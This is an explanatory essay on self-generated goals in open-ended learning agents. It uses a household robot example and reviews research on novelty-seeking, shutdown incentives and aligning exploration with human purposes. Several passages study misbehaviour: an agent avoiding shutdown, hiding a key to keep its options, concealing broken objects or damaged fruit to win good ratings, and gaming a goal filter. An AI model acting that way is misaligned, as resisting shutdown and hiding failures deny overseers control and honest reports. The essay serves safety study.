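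The new wording fits the warehouse robot well. Its programmer wrote the scoring rule explicitly, and the robot arrived at the goal of room C by learning. In a memorandum on the new definition, the OECD still maintains that the setting of objectives can always be traced back to a human who began the system's development, even if the objectives are implicit. It also acknowledges that some systems develop implicit sub-objectives.

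Both statements can be true, because a person can create a process without defining its results. A regulator who traces the robot's objectives back will find someone to question about the scoring rule. To explain why the robot went to room C on a particular night, the regulator would also have to ask who trained the encoder, who moved the door and who left the hatch open.

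## How self-generated goals can depart from what people want

Suppose a household robot with an arm and a camera has no assigned task while the family is out. Its program picks goals by multiplying their novelty by their reachability, as the warehouse robot's did. By evening it has unzipped a visitor's bag and emptied it, pushed a glass vase off a shelf and gone into a study that the family keeps private. The inside of the bag, the broken vase and the study were all unfamiliar and within reach, so the robot did what its programmer told it to do.

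The argument that goals like these will keep departing from what people want has four premises:

1. A novelty score takes no account of what people value.
2. Exploration changes the world, and some of the changes are permanent.
3. Nobody can list the robot's goals in advance.
4. The skills that the robot learns can serve other ends.

Each premise has a reply, and some of the replies are good.

### Novelty and human value

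The novelty formula $1/\sqrt{n}$ depends only on the visit count $n$. If the robot has recorded the vase on its shelf 400 times, that state has a novelty of 0.05. The vase in pieces and a new magazine on the table each have a novelty of 1 the first time the robot records them.

An agent that seeks novelty may even favour the things people protect. Families close the doors to private rooms and put fragile objects out of reach, so a robot has seen little of either. Something similar may have happened in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Once an agent with a random network distillation bonus had collected the points it could reliably get, Burda and colleagues often saw it jump back and forth over a moving skull, pass between laser gates and step on and off disappearing bridges. They suggest it did this because dangerous states are hard to reach and so stay rare in its experience. They noticed the behaviour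 while watching the agent and did not count how often it happened.

Curiosity can also make an agent careful. Burda and colleagues treated the death of a game character as an ordinary change of state, with no penalty. The agents still avoided dying, because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they already knew well. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) points out that such an agent avoids death only because restarting is boring, which does not guarantee safety. The same reward would have encouraged the agent to die if the game had restarted in an unfamiliar room each time.

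An agent that seeks novelty can break a vase the first time it tries, when breaking it is most novel, so the usual reply that novelty fades doesn't cover this kind of harm. Fading does help with repeated behavior. A robot that opens and shuts the fridge all afternoon will stop as this becomes familiar, and the agents that Burda and colleagues trained on novelty alone did stop using objects in the game once this became repetitive. But designers tend to see fading as a fault. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists the disappearance of the novelty signal as one of two serious drawbacks of random network distillation.

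### Changes that nobody can undo

An exploring agent takes actions whose consequences it doesn't yet understand. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) warns that an agent with a coherent plan of exploration could do more harm than one that acts at random. Suppose opening the bag takes six correct actions in a row, and the robot chooses each one from ten options. A robot that acts at random will succeed about once in a million attempts, but one that has made opening the bag its goal can practise until it succeeds every time.

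Hindsight relabelling could teach the robot to repeat an accident. If its elbow knocks the vase off the shelf, the program can store the attempt as a successful example of how to reach a state where a vase lies broken on the floor. That state is now in memory as a possible goal, and the robot has begun to learn how to break another vase.

Few experiments have directly measured the harm curiosity causes. The closest results are that Åström and colleagues' agent fell more often in Cliff Walking and that Duan and colleagues' agent chose dropped blocks as goals, but neither experiment was designed to measure harm. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) tests whether language models will accept reduced safety in order to explore, but it uses multiple-choice questions.

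There is a proof, however, about what thorough exploration leads to. Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes that an agent can get from any state to any other, so that it can recover from every mistake. A home with a glass vase is not like that. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, dropped the assumption. They studied agents that are certain to end up acting as well as possible from wherever they then are, in any environment a computer could simulate. In the strong version of this guarantee,

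$$V^*(h_t) - V^\pi(h_t) \to 0,$$

where $h_t$ is everything that has happened up to time $t$, $V^*$ is the best value available from there and $V^\pi$ is the value of the agent's own policy.

Suppose such an agent has tried some sequence of actions twelve times and never tries it again. Some possible environment has behaved exactly like the real one so far, but would give the maximum reward forever after a thirteenth attempt. The agent can't rule this environment out, and in it the agent would permanently fall short of the best value. To meet the guarantee, the agent must therefore keep trying every such sequence forever, provided the opportunity keeps coming up.

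If each attempt has at least a probability $\varepsilon$ of causing some event, the chance that the event still hasn't happened after $n$ attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this bound is 37% after 100 attempts and less than 1% after 500. Cohen and colleagues conclude that, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent. When the event is the agent's own destruction, they call the second outcome incapacitation. The proof assumes that the real environment offers no way to get almost the maximum reward forever, but the result holds for all known agents of this kind without that assumption.

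The theorem covers any event, including the breaking of a vase. But it applies to idealised agents that maximise reward over unlimited time, and it gives no time by which the vase will break. The proof also relies on a guarantee that none of the novelty-seeking agents in the experiments has.

An agent can also escape the result by giving up the guarantee. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent that chooses between a safe action, which always gives a reward of 0.5, and a risky one, which gives nothing but might at some unknown time start to give 1 forever. At first, trying the risky action once has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for always choosing the safe one. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, another attempt is worth at most 0.46, so the agent stops exploring. Cohen and colleagues find this reasonable. One of them gives the example of wondering as a child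 whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and never testing it. The household robot could compare its options in the same way, but if it counts only novelty, it will leave out the loss of the vase.

Confining exploration to a simulation prevents an agent from damaging real objects while it explores. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, considered open-ended search in the physical world too expensive to be practical anyway. They expected many of the near-term risks to arise when an agent leaves simulation and encounters something that was simulated incorrectly. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner that breaks a vase because nothing like it appeared in training and the robot has not learned that it is fragile.

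Simulation also gives up part of the appeal of open-ended learning. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) describes open-ended learning as useful in robotics where tasks are vague or the environment is unknown or changing. The robot can learn to handle zips and glass in general in a simulator, but the simulator doesn't contain this family's study. If the robot has to learn its way around the real home, some of the risk returns.

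Van Lier and colleagues would tolerate a fairly frequent failure if its effects are contained and easy to repair, but hold that a low probability does not make an irreversible harm acceptable. By that standard, rearranging the cushions is a nuisance, while breaking an heirloom is a real harm. The visitor's bag is harder to classify because the robot can put everything back, but it can't restore the visitor's privacy if it has stored pictures of the contents.

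### Goals that nobody can list in advance

Van Lier and colleagues doubt that a designer can go through the robot's possible goals and delete the bad ones, because a robot's purpose limits where it operates but does not settle what it will learn there. In *Position*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that systems of this kind are unpredictable by definition. Their definition comes from *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) and starts from an observer who watches what a system produces and tries to predict what comes next.

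Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the observer's error in predicting the output at time $T$ from what the observer had seen by time $t$. The system is open-ended for that observer if its outputs are both novel and learnable. They are novel if, for any $t$ and any later $T$, there is a still later $T'$ with

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)],$$

and learnable if watching for longer, until $t' > t$, improves the prediction of any output still to come:

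$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

If the household robot met both conditions, an owner who kept watching it would get better at predicting its goals, but one who stopped watching in March would find some of its later goals harder and harder to predict.

Sheth and colleagues infer that a single safety check is not enough. A robot may pass every test on the goals it has in March and still choose a goal in June that exceeds any acceptable level of risk. This is a good reason to repeat the check, but it doesn't show that the later goals will be harmful. They might all be harmless, such as new ways to stack cushions. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that their condition for misalignment does not follow from novelty and learnability alone, because it also needs a standard of human value. It is also unclear whether a robot in one house would meet the definition for long, since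 its state description can distinguish only a finite number of outcomes, even if that number is enormous.

Van Lier and colleagues answer their own worry by arguing that people can predict what an agent cannot do even when they can't predict what it will do. A dog's owner can't list everything the dog will chase but knows that it can't open a locked cupboard. Similarly, people can predict that a robot without an arm will not unzip a bag. This works well for a robot whose abilities don't change, but less well for one like H-GRAIL, which uses each skill to discover goals that were previously out of its reach. A family that keeps things away from such a robot by putting them on a high shelf might find a few months later that it has learned to reach them.

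The designer could also use self-generated goals only for training. The robot would explore before delivery and, once with the family, pursue only goals that somebody gave it, as in the second phase of the REAL competition. That would have kept the robot out of the study. This is probably the best approach for a robot that can learn everything it needs in advance, but it won't work for one that is supposed to keep learning in the home.

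### Skills that serve other ends

The robot keeps the skills it learned in training even if it never sets itself another goal. A goal-conditioned policy works the same way whoever supplies the goal. A robot that has learned to open zips can fetch pills from a handbag for its owner or steal a wallet from one for a burglar.

Defenders of open-ended learning see this flexibility as its main purpose. Van Lier and colleagues note that unanticipated skills may let a robot meet requests nobody foresaw. The same flexibility also supports the worry about misuse, and Hughes and colleagues include dual use among the dangers of open-ended systems. Experiments give some support to both sides, since agents such as ULEE's succeeded at tasks they had never practised. But those tasks were harmless, such as opening a door in a grid world, so the claim about misuse is inferred from the policies' general abilities.

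The danger also exists when a person teaches a robot to open bags, but then at least one person knows about the skill and can decide who may use it. When the robot learns the skill by itself, the family may find out only after somebody has used it.

### Control and creativity

Producing things its designer did not think of makes a search both useful and hard to steer. Ecoffet and colleagues analyse this tension by separating three levels. The ideal objective is what the designer has in mind, including that nobody gets hurt. The explicit incentives are what the program rewards. The agent incentives are what drives the resulting agent, if it can itself learn.

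For the household robot, the ideal objective might be to learn a wide range of useful skills without breaking anything, while the explicit incentive is novelty multiplied by reachability. This incentive is only a guess about what will lead to useful skills, whereas an image classifier's incentive is close to its designer's objective because both concern accuracy. Ecoffet and colleagues expect such indirectness to make safety harder to achieve. They compare the designer to someone who regulates an economy or decides how to distribute research funds.

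Ecoffet and colleagues' main case study is biological evolution, which selected for survival and reproduction but produced people who use birth control. In some ways they welcome this divergence. Much of what people find worthwhile, such as art, justice and love for its own sake, might have disappeared if humans had pursued only reproduction. An agent that departs from its explicit incentives could therefore end up closer to what people value. But the example shows only that this can happen, and Ecoffet and colleagues do not claim that it usually does.

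Human attempts to steer evolution have had mixed results. Breeders made foxes tame within 30 generations, but an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia caused great ecological damage without reducing the problem they were meant to solve. Ecoffet and colleagues conclude that the evidence doesn't settle whether people can control open-ended search. To help answer the question, they propose running a search for a while, copying it, continuing the copies with different random numbers, and measuring how far apart the results drift. For a household robot, this would show whether one accident changes the goals it pursues a year later.

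These comparisons probably make today's robots look harder to control than they are. Programmers can edit a robot's novelty measure, though they still have to know what to change it to.

Sheth and colleagues are more worried. They argue that guidance can go out of date as the agent and its surroundings change, that alignment has no fixed objective to check the system against, and that small early differences can grow until nobody can trace why the system did something. They also claim that speed, novelty and safety form an "impossible triangle", in which improving any two makes the third worse. They support this mainly with reasoning and with incidents involving language-model agents, and it seems too strong as a general law. Glass-detecting sensors, for example, could make the household robot safer without making it slower or less inventive. The triangle is more plausible for a system that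 has already made such easy improvements.

Their practical position is milder than the triangle implies. They do not want to restrict all open-ended research, and they accept freer exploration in art and games than in robotics or medicine. They also acknowledge that open-ended methods can make other systems more robust, for example by generating difficult test cases.

### The case for building open-ended systems anyway

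Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that AI cannot become superhuman across a wide range of tasks without being open-ended. Such a system would have to keep finding things that no person knows but that people could still learn from. A model trained on a fixed dataset is not open-ended by their definition, because an observer who had learned the patterns in that data would eventually find nothing new in the model's output. They doubt that anyone could collect a suitable dataset in advance, since discovery depends on trying something, seeing what happens and deciding what to try next. They name agents that set their own goals as one way to generate that experience.

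Some systems are open-ended within limits. AlphaGo kept finding strategies that surprised expert players and that they could learn from, but only in Go. AdA, an agent trained on tasks drawn from a space of 25 billion in a simulated 3D world, kept acquiring new abilities for about a month before the novelty began to level off.

This argument supports having a process that generates new knowledge, but not necessarily one that chooses its own goals by novelty, because people could choose the questions and have the machine find the answers. It also has little bearing on a household robot, whose owners want clean floors and don't need it to keep making discoveries.

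Hughes and colleagues describe many of the same dangers as Sheth and colleagues. Their list includes harm from systems that act directly on the world, discoveries too complex for people to judge, and the lack of a well-defined objective that a person could adjust. They also fear that society will adapt too slowly and that parts that are safe separately will interact badly. They treat solutions to these problems as minimum requirements, partly because a system that people can no longer understand is no longer learnable for them, and so is no longer open-ended by their definition. Such a system would still keep running, however. Hughes and colleagues want safety research to proceed alongside the development of these systems, while Sheth and colleagues want it to come before deployment.

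### How this differs from other failures

A robot can break a vase for several reasons, and they call for different repairs.

| Kind of failure | What the robot is after | Why the vase breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Goal generated from novelty | An unfamiliar state | The robot has never seen the vase in pieces |
| Badly written reward | Dirt collected | Broken glass counts as dirt |
| Goal misgeneralisation | A clear floor | In training, everything on the floor was rubbish |
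| Instrumental goal | Its charger, so that it can finish cleaning | The vase is in the way |

A badly written reward is a failed attempt to describe what someone wants. Ecoffet and colleagues mention a vacuum cleaner rewarded for collecting dirt, which could puncture its own bag and collect the same dirt for ever. The designer can compare this behaviour with the intended result, a clean floor, and correct the reward. A novelty measure doesn't describe an intended result, so it can work perfectly, with no loophole for the agent to exploit, and still lead the agent to the visitor's bag.

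Ecoffet and colleagues count any gap between the ideal objective and the explicit incentives as a specification problem, and by that definition the household robot has one too. But its problem is different because, after correcting the reward for one goal, the programmer still has to deal with all the goals the robot has yet to generate.

In goal misgeneralisation, an agent learns to pursue something other than what its training rewarded, and the difference shows only when circumstances change. This could also happen to a robot rewarded for seeking novelty. If most new objects in training were brightly coloured, the robot might learn to pursue bright colours instead, and would then ignore a new grey object. The robot that emptied the bag was pursuing what its program rewarded, so it was not a case of goal misgeneralisation.

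An instrumental goal is a means to something else. A robot that moves the vase to reach its charger would leave it alone if there were another route. Another route would not stop the novelty-seeking robot from trying to break the vase, because the broken vase is its goal.

### Reasons to resist being switched off

Instrumental goals also matter because almost any goal seems to give an agent some reason to stay switched on. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a person can press a robot's off switch, but the robot can disable it first. A robot that takes its objective for granted has an incentive to disable the switch unless the person is perfectly rational, because the person can only add mistakes. Turner and colleagues proved a more general result in 2021. As *SurvAIval* (2026) summarises it, if shutdown is a state that the agent can never leave, the policy with the best long-run average reward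 avoids shutdown for most reward functions.

A result about "most reward functions" may not apply to a particular robot's reward function. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that the theorems concern whole distributions of goals, so they show what is typical and not what holds for each goal. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that facts about most alternative value functions tell us little about how an agent with its own values will behave. The effects of pursuing novelty therefore have to be examined directly.

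If the robot expects an average novelty reward of 0.1 per step and $\gamma$ is 0.99, its discounted future rewards total $0.1/0.01 = 10$. Being off for good gives a total of 0, so it does better to stay on. If the program also subtracts 0.2 at every step, to discourage dawdling, the total for staying on is −10 and the robot does better to be off. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves a similar result for idealised agents, which seek death when their rewards are negative and avoid it when they are positive. Novelty rewards are normally positive, so a plain novelty-seeker has a reason to avoid shutdown.

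In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau considered a related case, an ideal agent that seeks knowledge. They gave it access to a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent would use the box to show itself the maximum reward forever, and would then only have to survive. The knowledge-seeking agent would have little use for the box, because it learns little about the world from observations it has made up. It would also care about more than survival, since staying intact isn't enough to learn anything. It would still try to stop its surroundings from modifying its program, because a modified agent might no longer learn. Ring and Orseau argue for most of this but don't formally prove it.

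A robot that counts visits would lack the protection against the delusion box. It could have the box display random static, which would always look new. It would then have much the same interest in mere survival as the ordinary agent.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) identifies a gap in the general argument for resistance to shutdown. An agent may have other goals, such as respect for what people want, that outweigh the benefit of staying on. This is a fair point about agents with many goals, but it doesn't apply to a robot whose only goal is novelty.

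The better reassurance is that current goal-setting programs plan very little. They pursue one goal at a time, and a robot cannot learn to avoid the off switch, or the person reaching for it, if its state includes neither. If its state did include them, and people often interrupted it on the way to a goal, it could learn to avoid people's hands because the interrupted attempts had failed. No experiment described here has tested this with a novelty-seeking robot. The nearest evidence comes from the game-playing agents that avoided death because it returned them to places they had already seen. A robot that was always restarted at its charging dock would have a similar reason to avoid the off switch.

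Unlike a novelty reward, an empowerment reward directly encourages an agent to keep its options open. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) argues that an agent with an empowerment reward can seek power for its own sake, not just as a means to other goals.

A novelty-seeker values its options only for the new states they lead to. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for each square it enters for the first time and 0 otherwise, and a one-square cupboard would lock it in permanently. If 200 other squares are unexplored and it can enter one per step, exploring them has a discounted value of about 87 with $\gamma = 0.99$, compared with 1 for the cupboard, so a robot that plans ahead stays out. Once it has visited all 200, it enters the cupboard because that is the only new square left. Similarly, if breaking the vase would get the robot locked away, a far-sighted robot might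 leave it alone for months, then break it once nothing else in the house was new.

An empowerment reward would keep the robot out of the cupboard permanently. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) argues that maximising empowerment would discourage irreversible side effects but would also encourage an agent to interfere with what others do. For example, if a family locked its study, the robot could reach fewer places, so it would have a reason to hide the key.

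## Tying self-generated goals to human purposes

The household robot emptied the visitor's bag because its program had no information about what the family wanted. The family could give it a list of tasks instead, but then it would learn only what somebody had thought to ask for. Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues propose that people tell the robot their purposes and let it find its own goals within them. Other researchers have tried filtering goals with a language model, letting people steer exploration, or letting users adjust the reward.

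### Purposes, desires and goals

In this framework, a purpose is what a designer or user wants the robot to learn, do or avoid, whatever the setting. Keeping fruit sorted is a purpose that applies in a kitchen, a shop or an orchard. A domain is one such setting together with the robot's body.

The robot represents its objectives as desires, which also don't depend on the domain. Some desires are needs, which the designer builds in before delivery, such as keeping the battery charged, avoiding collisions or satisfying curiosity. Others are missions, which the robot acquires later, usually from a user's instructions, demonstrations or praise. In each domain, the robot looks for concrete goals that satisfy its desires, such as having the apples in one box and the pears in another. The robot that emptied the bag had a need for novelty but no missions.

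To define alignment, Baldassarre and colleagues compare the states that would satisfy the person with those that would satisfy the robot. Let $e_h(s)$ be how the person would describe state $s$ after observing it, and $P_h$ the set of descriptions that fulfil the purpose. Let $e_r(s)$ and $P_r$ be the robot's equivalents. The two sets of states are

$$G_h = \{s : e_h(s) \in P_h\}, \qquad G_r = \{s : e_r(s) \in P_r\},$$

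and the robot is aligned with the person on this purpose if $G_h = G_r$. The robot's internal description can be a list of numbers that means nothing to the person, provided that it picks out the same states.

Suppose a kitchen table holds two boxes, a red apple, a green apple and two green pears. A person wants each kind of fruit in its own box. Each fruit can go in either box, which gives 16 arrangements, and two of them satisfy the person. A robot that can tell apples from pears will pick out the same two. A robot that recognises only colour will pick out the two arrangements that put the red apple in one box and the three green fruits in the other, and neither is what the person wants.

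### Where the links can fail

The colour-sorting robot has the wrong purpose. Baldassarre and colleagues describe three ways to give a robot the right one, and each can go wrong. A designer can build in the purpose, but may misjudge what users want. A user can give an instruction, but it may be ambiguous, since "sort the fruit" could mean by kind, size or ripeness. The robot can learn from examples, but it needs many of them and may still generalise badly. If all the apples were red whenever the user praised the robot, sorting by colour and sorting by kind would fit the praise equally well.

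Even with the right mission, the robot has to work out what that mission means in each domain. In an orchard, most of the fruit is still on the trees, so the robot has to decide whether sorting includes picking. A robot that strips the trees to fill its boxes can sort fruit but has misjudged what its purpose requires in an orchard.

The robot also has to be able to reach its goals. Let $R(s)$ be its competence at producing state $s$, for instance its probability of success within a time limit. A user who just wants sorted fruit needs only one good arrangement:

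$$\exists\, s \in G_h : R(s) > \text{threshold}.$$

A shopkeeper who will later ask for particular arrangements needs the robot to master all of them:

$$\forall\, s \in G_h : R(s) > \text{threshold}.$$

The shopkeeper's case is open-ended learning within a boundary. For such cases, Baldassarre and colleagues propose training the robot to maximise its average competence over its goals. But the average covers $G_r$, the robot's version of the purpose, so the colour-sorting robot could get the maximum score of 1 without sorting the fruit correctly. Someone has to check separately that $G_r$ is the right set of goals.

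Finally, desires can conflict. The framework gives each desire a priority $\pi_i$ and can add them up:

$$U = \sum_i \pi_i u_i,$$

where $u_i$ is how well the state satisfies desire $i$. Baldassarre and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical robot that has a mission to visit a person during the day, with priority 10, and a need to recharge, with priority 2. Suppose a visit is worth 1 and recharging an almost empty battery is worth 3. The visit scores 10 and recharging scores 6, so the robot keeps visiting and risks running out of power. At night, it disturbs the person's sleep on its way to the charger. The user then lowers the mission's priority to 5 and gives night-time approaches a negative value. Recharging now wins by 6 to 5 when the battery is low, and the robot leaves the sleeper alone.

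The user had to see the bad behaviour before correcting it, which is acceptable for a flat battery but not for a broken heirloom. The definition of alignment has a related gap, because $G_h$ depends on what the person observes. If a crushed pear lies hidden under the apples, the person sees a well-sorted box, so that state belongs to $G_h$. A robot could satisfy this definition by learning to hide damaged fruit.

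### A test with coloured cubes

*Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes* (Cartoni, Cioccolini and Baldassarre, 2025) implements part of the framework as a program for a simulated robot arm. The user speaks a purpose, such as "learn to manipulate blue objects". An object detector lists what is on the table, and a language model picks the ones that matter for the purpose. The arm starts near one of these objects and explores.

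Its reward has three equal parts. The first is for novelty, measured by how much the predictions of several models differ. The second is for having the gripper within 15 centimetres of a relevant object, and the third is for lifting the object at least 5 centimetres. The robot then practises recreating images from its own memory, so it still generates its own goals.

The table had three cubes and two boxes. After the robot had explored, Cartoni and colleagues tested it on 24 goals, of which 6 were arm postures, 2 involved reaching a cube, 8 involved pushing one, and 8 involved putting one in a box. With the purpose "blue" or "green", the robot did much better on goals for the matching cube than robots using two existing methods, one based on seeking novelty and the other on changing the surroundings. It learned to put the cube in a box, which robots using the other methods had not begun to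 learn. It lost some performance on goals for the other cube, and robots using any of the methods did about equally well on postures.

Most conditions had only three runs, and the lifting reward makes the result hard to interpret. The researchers wrote that reward by hand, and lifting a cube is a large part of putting it in a box. They did not report results for the other methods with the same reward for every cube, so some of the gain may come from the lifting reward rather than the focus on one colour. Pushing is better evidence because no part of the reward was specifically for pushing.

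The user chose which class of tasks mattered, the language model selected the objects relevant to that class, and the researchers defined handling an object as approaching and lifting it. Within those limits, the robot could discover what else it could do with a cube. Picking the blue cube out of three is an easy test for a language model, though, and an instruction like "Keep the children's things safe" would be much harder. PILLAR-Robots, the European project that helped fund the work, planned to build demonstrators for real applications, according to its description on CORDIS, the EU's research project database.

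### Filtering goals by human interest

A robot designed to serve a user's purpose needs the user to specify it. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) wanted agents to keep learning worthwhile things without being given a purpose. They point out that learning progress can't distinguish worthwhile skills from trivial ones, so an agent could go on forever learning to arrange silverware in slightly different ways. Every formula for interestingness that they reviewed had similar problems, so they used a language model to judge what was interesting. The model had been trained on an enormous amount of human writing, including what people say they find interesting or boring.

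The program first weights each task by the agent's learning progress on it. A language model then receives a list of the tasks the agent already does well and predicts which of the others people would find interesting. The program multiplies the weight of each task predicted to be boring by 0.001, then picks tasks with probability proportional to their weights.

In one test, Zhang and colleagues used Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to *Minecraft* in which the agent collects materials and makes tools. They selected 15 of the game's tasks as interesting, then added 90 boring ones, such as collecting a certain number of pieces of wood, and 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed. If the agent were making equal progress on all 105 learnable tasks, the interesting ones would get 14% of its practice without the filter and 99% with it.

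Zhang and colleagues also tested the method in BabyAI, a grid world in which the agent follows written instructions, and in a simulated kitchen. The table gives the median number of tasks learned over ten runs. A task counted as learned once the agent's success rate reached 20%, or 60% in the kitchen.

| Test | Random choice | Learning progress | Learning progress and interest |
|---|---|---|---|
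| Crafter, interesting tasks | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| Crafter, all tasks | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| BabyAI | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Kitchen | 0 | 2 | 13 |

In Crafter, the agent with the filter also learned more of the boring tasks, even though it rarely practised them. This makes sense because an agent that can collect one piece of wood has learned most of what it needs to collect three.

The language model's choices worked almost as well as a perfect filter that used the researchers' own classification, so the model could recognise trivial variations of a task, including combined tasks and tasks with a different name but the same outcome. Nobody asked any users, so the result doesn't show that the model can judge what a particular family would find worthwhile. The kitchen comparison also favoured the filter, because the language model GPT-4 generated tasks to suit the agent's abilities, while the other two methods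 used randomly assembled tasks, many of them far too hard for a beginner.

An interesting goal can also be unsafe. When the kitchen agent could find a potato and a knife, GPT-4 suggested slicing the potato. That is a sensible next step in a simulator, but with a real robot, a filter for interest would not check whether a child was standing next to it.

Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, gave the language model a larger role. The model proposes a task in words, then writes the program for a simulated world, the reward and the conditions for ending an attempt. For example, the agent might have to kick a ball into a moving target, or steer the ball around the same target without touching it. If the program doesn't compile, the model gets up to five tries to fix it. The system also compares the new task with the most similar ones in an archive and discards it if it isn't interestingly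 different. The archive includes tasks the agent failed, so the model can propose something easier next time.

With this method, the language model chooses the task and the agent decides how to carry it out. The agent influences the choice only through its successes and failures, which affect the next proposal. The company that trained the model, the people whose writing it learned from and the researchers who wrote its instructions also partly determine which tasks it chooses, but ordinary users have no direct say.

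### Steering exploration with comparisons

People can also influence exploration directly, without writing a reward. Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023), in *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*, showed people two states that an agent had visited and asked which was closer to a given target. A network learns from the answers to estimate a distance $d(s,g)$ between state $s$ and target $g$, such that the probability of a person choosing $s_1$ over $s_2$ is

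$$\frac{e^{-d(s_1,g)}}{e^{-d(s_1,g)} + e^{-d(s_2,g)}}.$$

The agent picks a visited state to return to, with probability proportional to $e^{-\alpha d(s,g)}$, and explores at random from there. The number $\alpha$ sets how much the agent relies on the estimates. For two states at estimated distances of 1 and 3, it picks the closer one 88% of the time if $\alpha$ is 1, and half the time if $\alpha$ is 0. If people had ranked the states in the wrong order, an agent with $\alpha = 1$ would still explore from the better one 12% of the time.

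The comparisons affect only where the agent explores. It uses hindsight relabelling, which requires no human judgements, to learn how to reach states, so a wrong answer can waste its time without teaching it that a bad outcome is good. In a test with artificial errors, the agent took longer to learn as the errors increased, but still succeeded.

Torne and colleagues tested the method on six simulated tasks, such as stacking blocks and finding a way through a maze, using a program in place of people to supply the comparisons. It beat methods that explored without guidance and one that turned people's preferences into a reward. For a simulated kitchen task, they then collected 2,678 answers from 109 people in 13 countries. At the reported speed of 30 answers in under two minutes, the answers took less than three hours in total. The agent learned better from these answers than from the program's,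 perhaps because people noticed useful things that the program's simple formula left out.

About 130 answers over 20 hours, along with five initial demonstrations, were enough for a real robot to learn to pick up an object and put it down elsewhere. For a drawing task, 150 answers over 6 hours were enough.

People chose the final target in all these experiments, and the agent was free to find its own route, so the states it returned to were subgoals. The same kind of comparison could help an agent with no target if people judged which of two states looked more useful to learn about, but Torne and colleagues didn't test this. Asking people which state is closer to the target would also do little to protect the vase, because a robot that has nearly reached the charger over broken glass is closer to it than one waiting behind an intact vase.

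### Rewards that users can adjust

David Silver and Richard Sutton proposed in 2025 that users should be able to influence an agent's reward. They expect agents to learn mainly from their own experience, with rewards based on measurements of the world instead of people's judgement of each action. For a user who wants to get fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and number of steps. A neural network would choose and combine these measurements. The user's feedback on how satisfied they are would adjust the network over time, and so determine which results the agent pursues. If the reward began to cause harm, people could express concern and the network would change before the harm became serious.

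This was a proposal, not an experiment. It would give an agent wide freedom to choose its methods, and any goals it set itself would be subgoals of the user's broad aim. Whoever provides the feedback could correct the agent. In the household, that would be the family, while the visitor whose bag the robot emptied would have no say.

Suppose the family's robot gets rewards for clean floors and for new skills, each with a weight of 1. After the incident with the bag, the family gives it a low rating, and the program cuts the weight on new skills to 0.2. The robot will now explore everything less, including things the family would have liked it to learn. To make it leave bags alone and keep exploring other things, the reward needs a measurement that distinguishes bags from other objects. Silver and Sutton's network could learn to use one, but the family's rating alone doesn't show which part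 of the day they disliked.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objects that this leaves the problem of alignment unsolved, because feedback can reward an agent for appearing to behave well. Suppose the family rates the robot 1 out of 5 when it finds a vase broken or missing, and 4 when it notices nothing wrong. If the robot sweeps the pieces into the bin and the family notices the vase is gone on one day in five, the average rating is $0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 4 = 3.4$, compared with 1 if the family finds the pieces on the floor. Training on the rating would teach the robot to hide breakages. Byrnes thinks it makes little difference whether an agent does this to get a high rating or has simply become the kind of agent that hides things.

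Developers can correct the reward when they catch an agent cheating. Byrnes agrees that this usually works, and in 2025 he expected it to keep working for the language models of the time. If a company can train a model to get the right answer in mathematics, it can also train it not to lie flagrantly. He objects that this approach could fail for the more powerful agents that Silver and Sutton have in mind, which would get almost all their behaviour from reinforcement learning. These agents would never stop learning, so few situations would stay unfamiliar to them for long. But later correction cannot undo an irreversible action, and an agent can also deliberately avoid situations that would have taught it something different.

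Some argue, more optimistically, that developers will have to solve this problem anyway, because an agent that cheats on its reward is not much use. If so, the methods that make agents capable would also help to align them. But developers can fix only the cheating they find. An agent might behave well in every situation they have tested and still cheat in an extreme one, where the damage could be greatest.

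Byrnes suggests studying the drives behind human kindness and the wish for others' approval, in the hope of building something like them into an agent's reward. He offers this as useful research, not as a plan for safe AI. People would still have to edit the reward if those drives turned out badly, and the agent's circumstances could change faster than people could edit it.

### When the stand-in becomes the target

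Each of these methods replaces what people want with something a program can calculate, such as a language model's judgement or a user's rating. The harm caused by an error in that substitute depends on whether the program merely consults the substitute or tries to maximise it.

Suppose a program proposes 1,000 goals, of which 10 are worthwhile, and a filter judges 99% of the goals correctly. The filter will pass about 10 worthwhile goals and about 10 worthless ones, so half of the robot's goals will be worthwhile, compared with 1% without the filter. But if the program that proposes goals also gets a reward for each one that passes, it can learn which worthless goals the filter accepts and produce more of them. The filter is still as accurate on the original 1,000 goals, but nearly every goal it now passes could be worthless.

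Zhang and colleagues expect this to happen to any model of interestingness that becomes a target. In their experiments, the agent earned rewards for completing tasks, not for finding interesting ones, so it had no incentive to exploit the language model's mistakes. They suggest regularly updating the model with new human judgements. Faldor and colleagues' second check should catch tasks that are too similar to earlier ones, but it also relies on a language model's judgement of what is interesting, so both models could make the same mistake.

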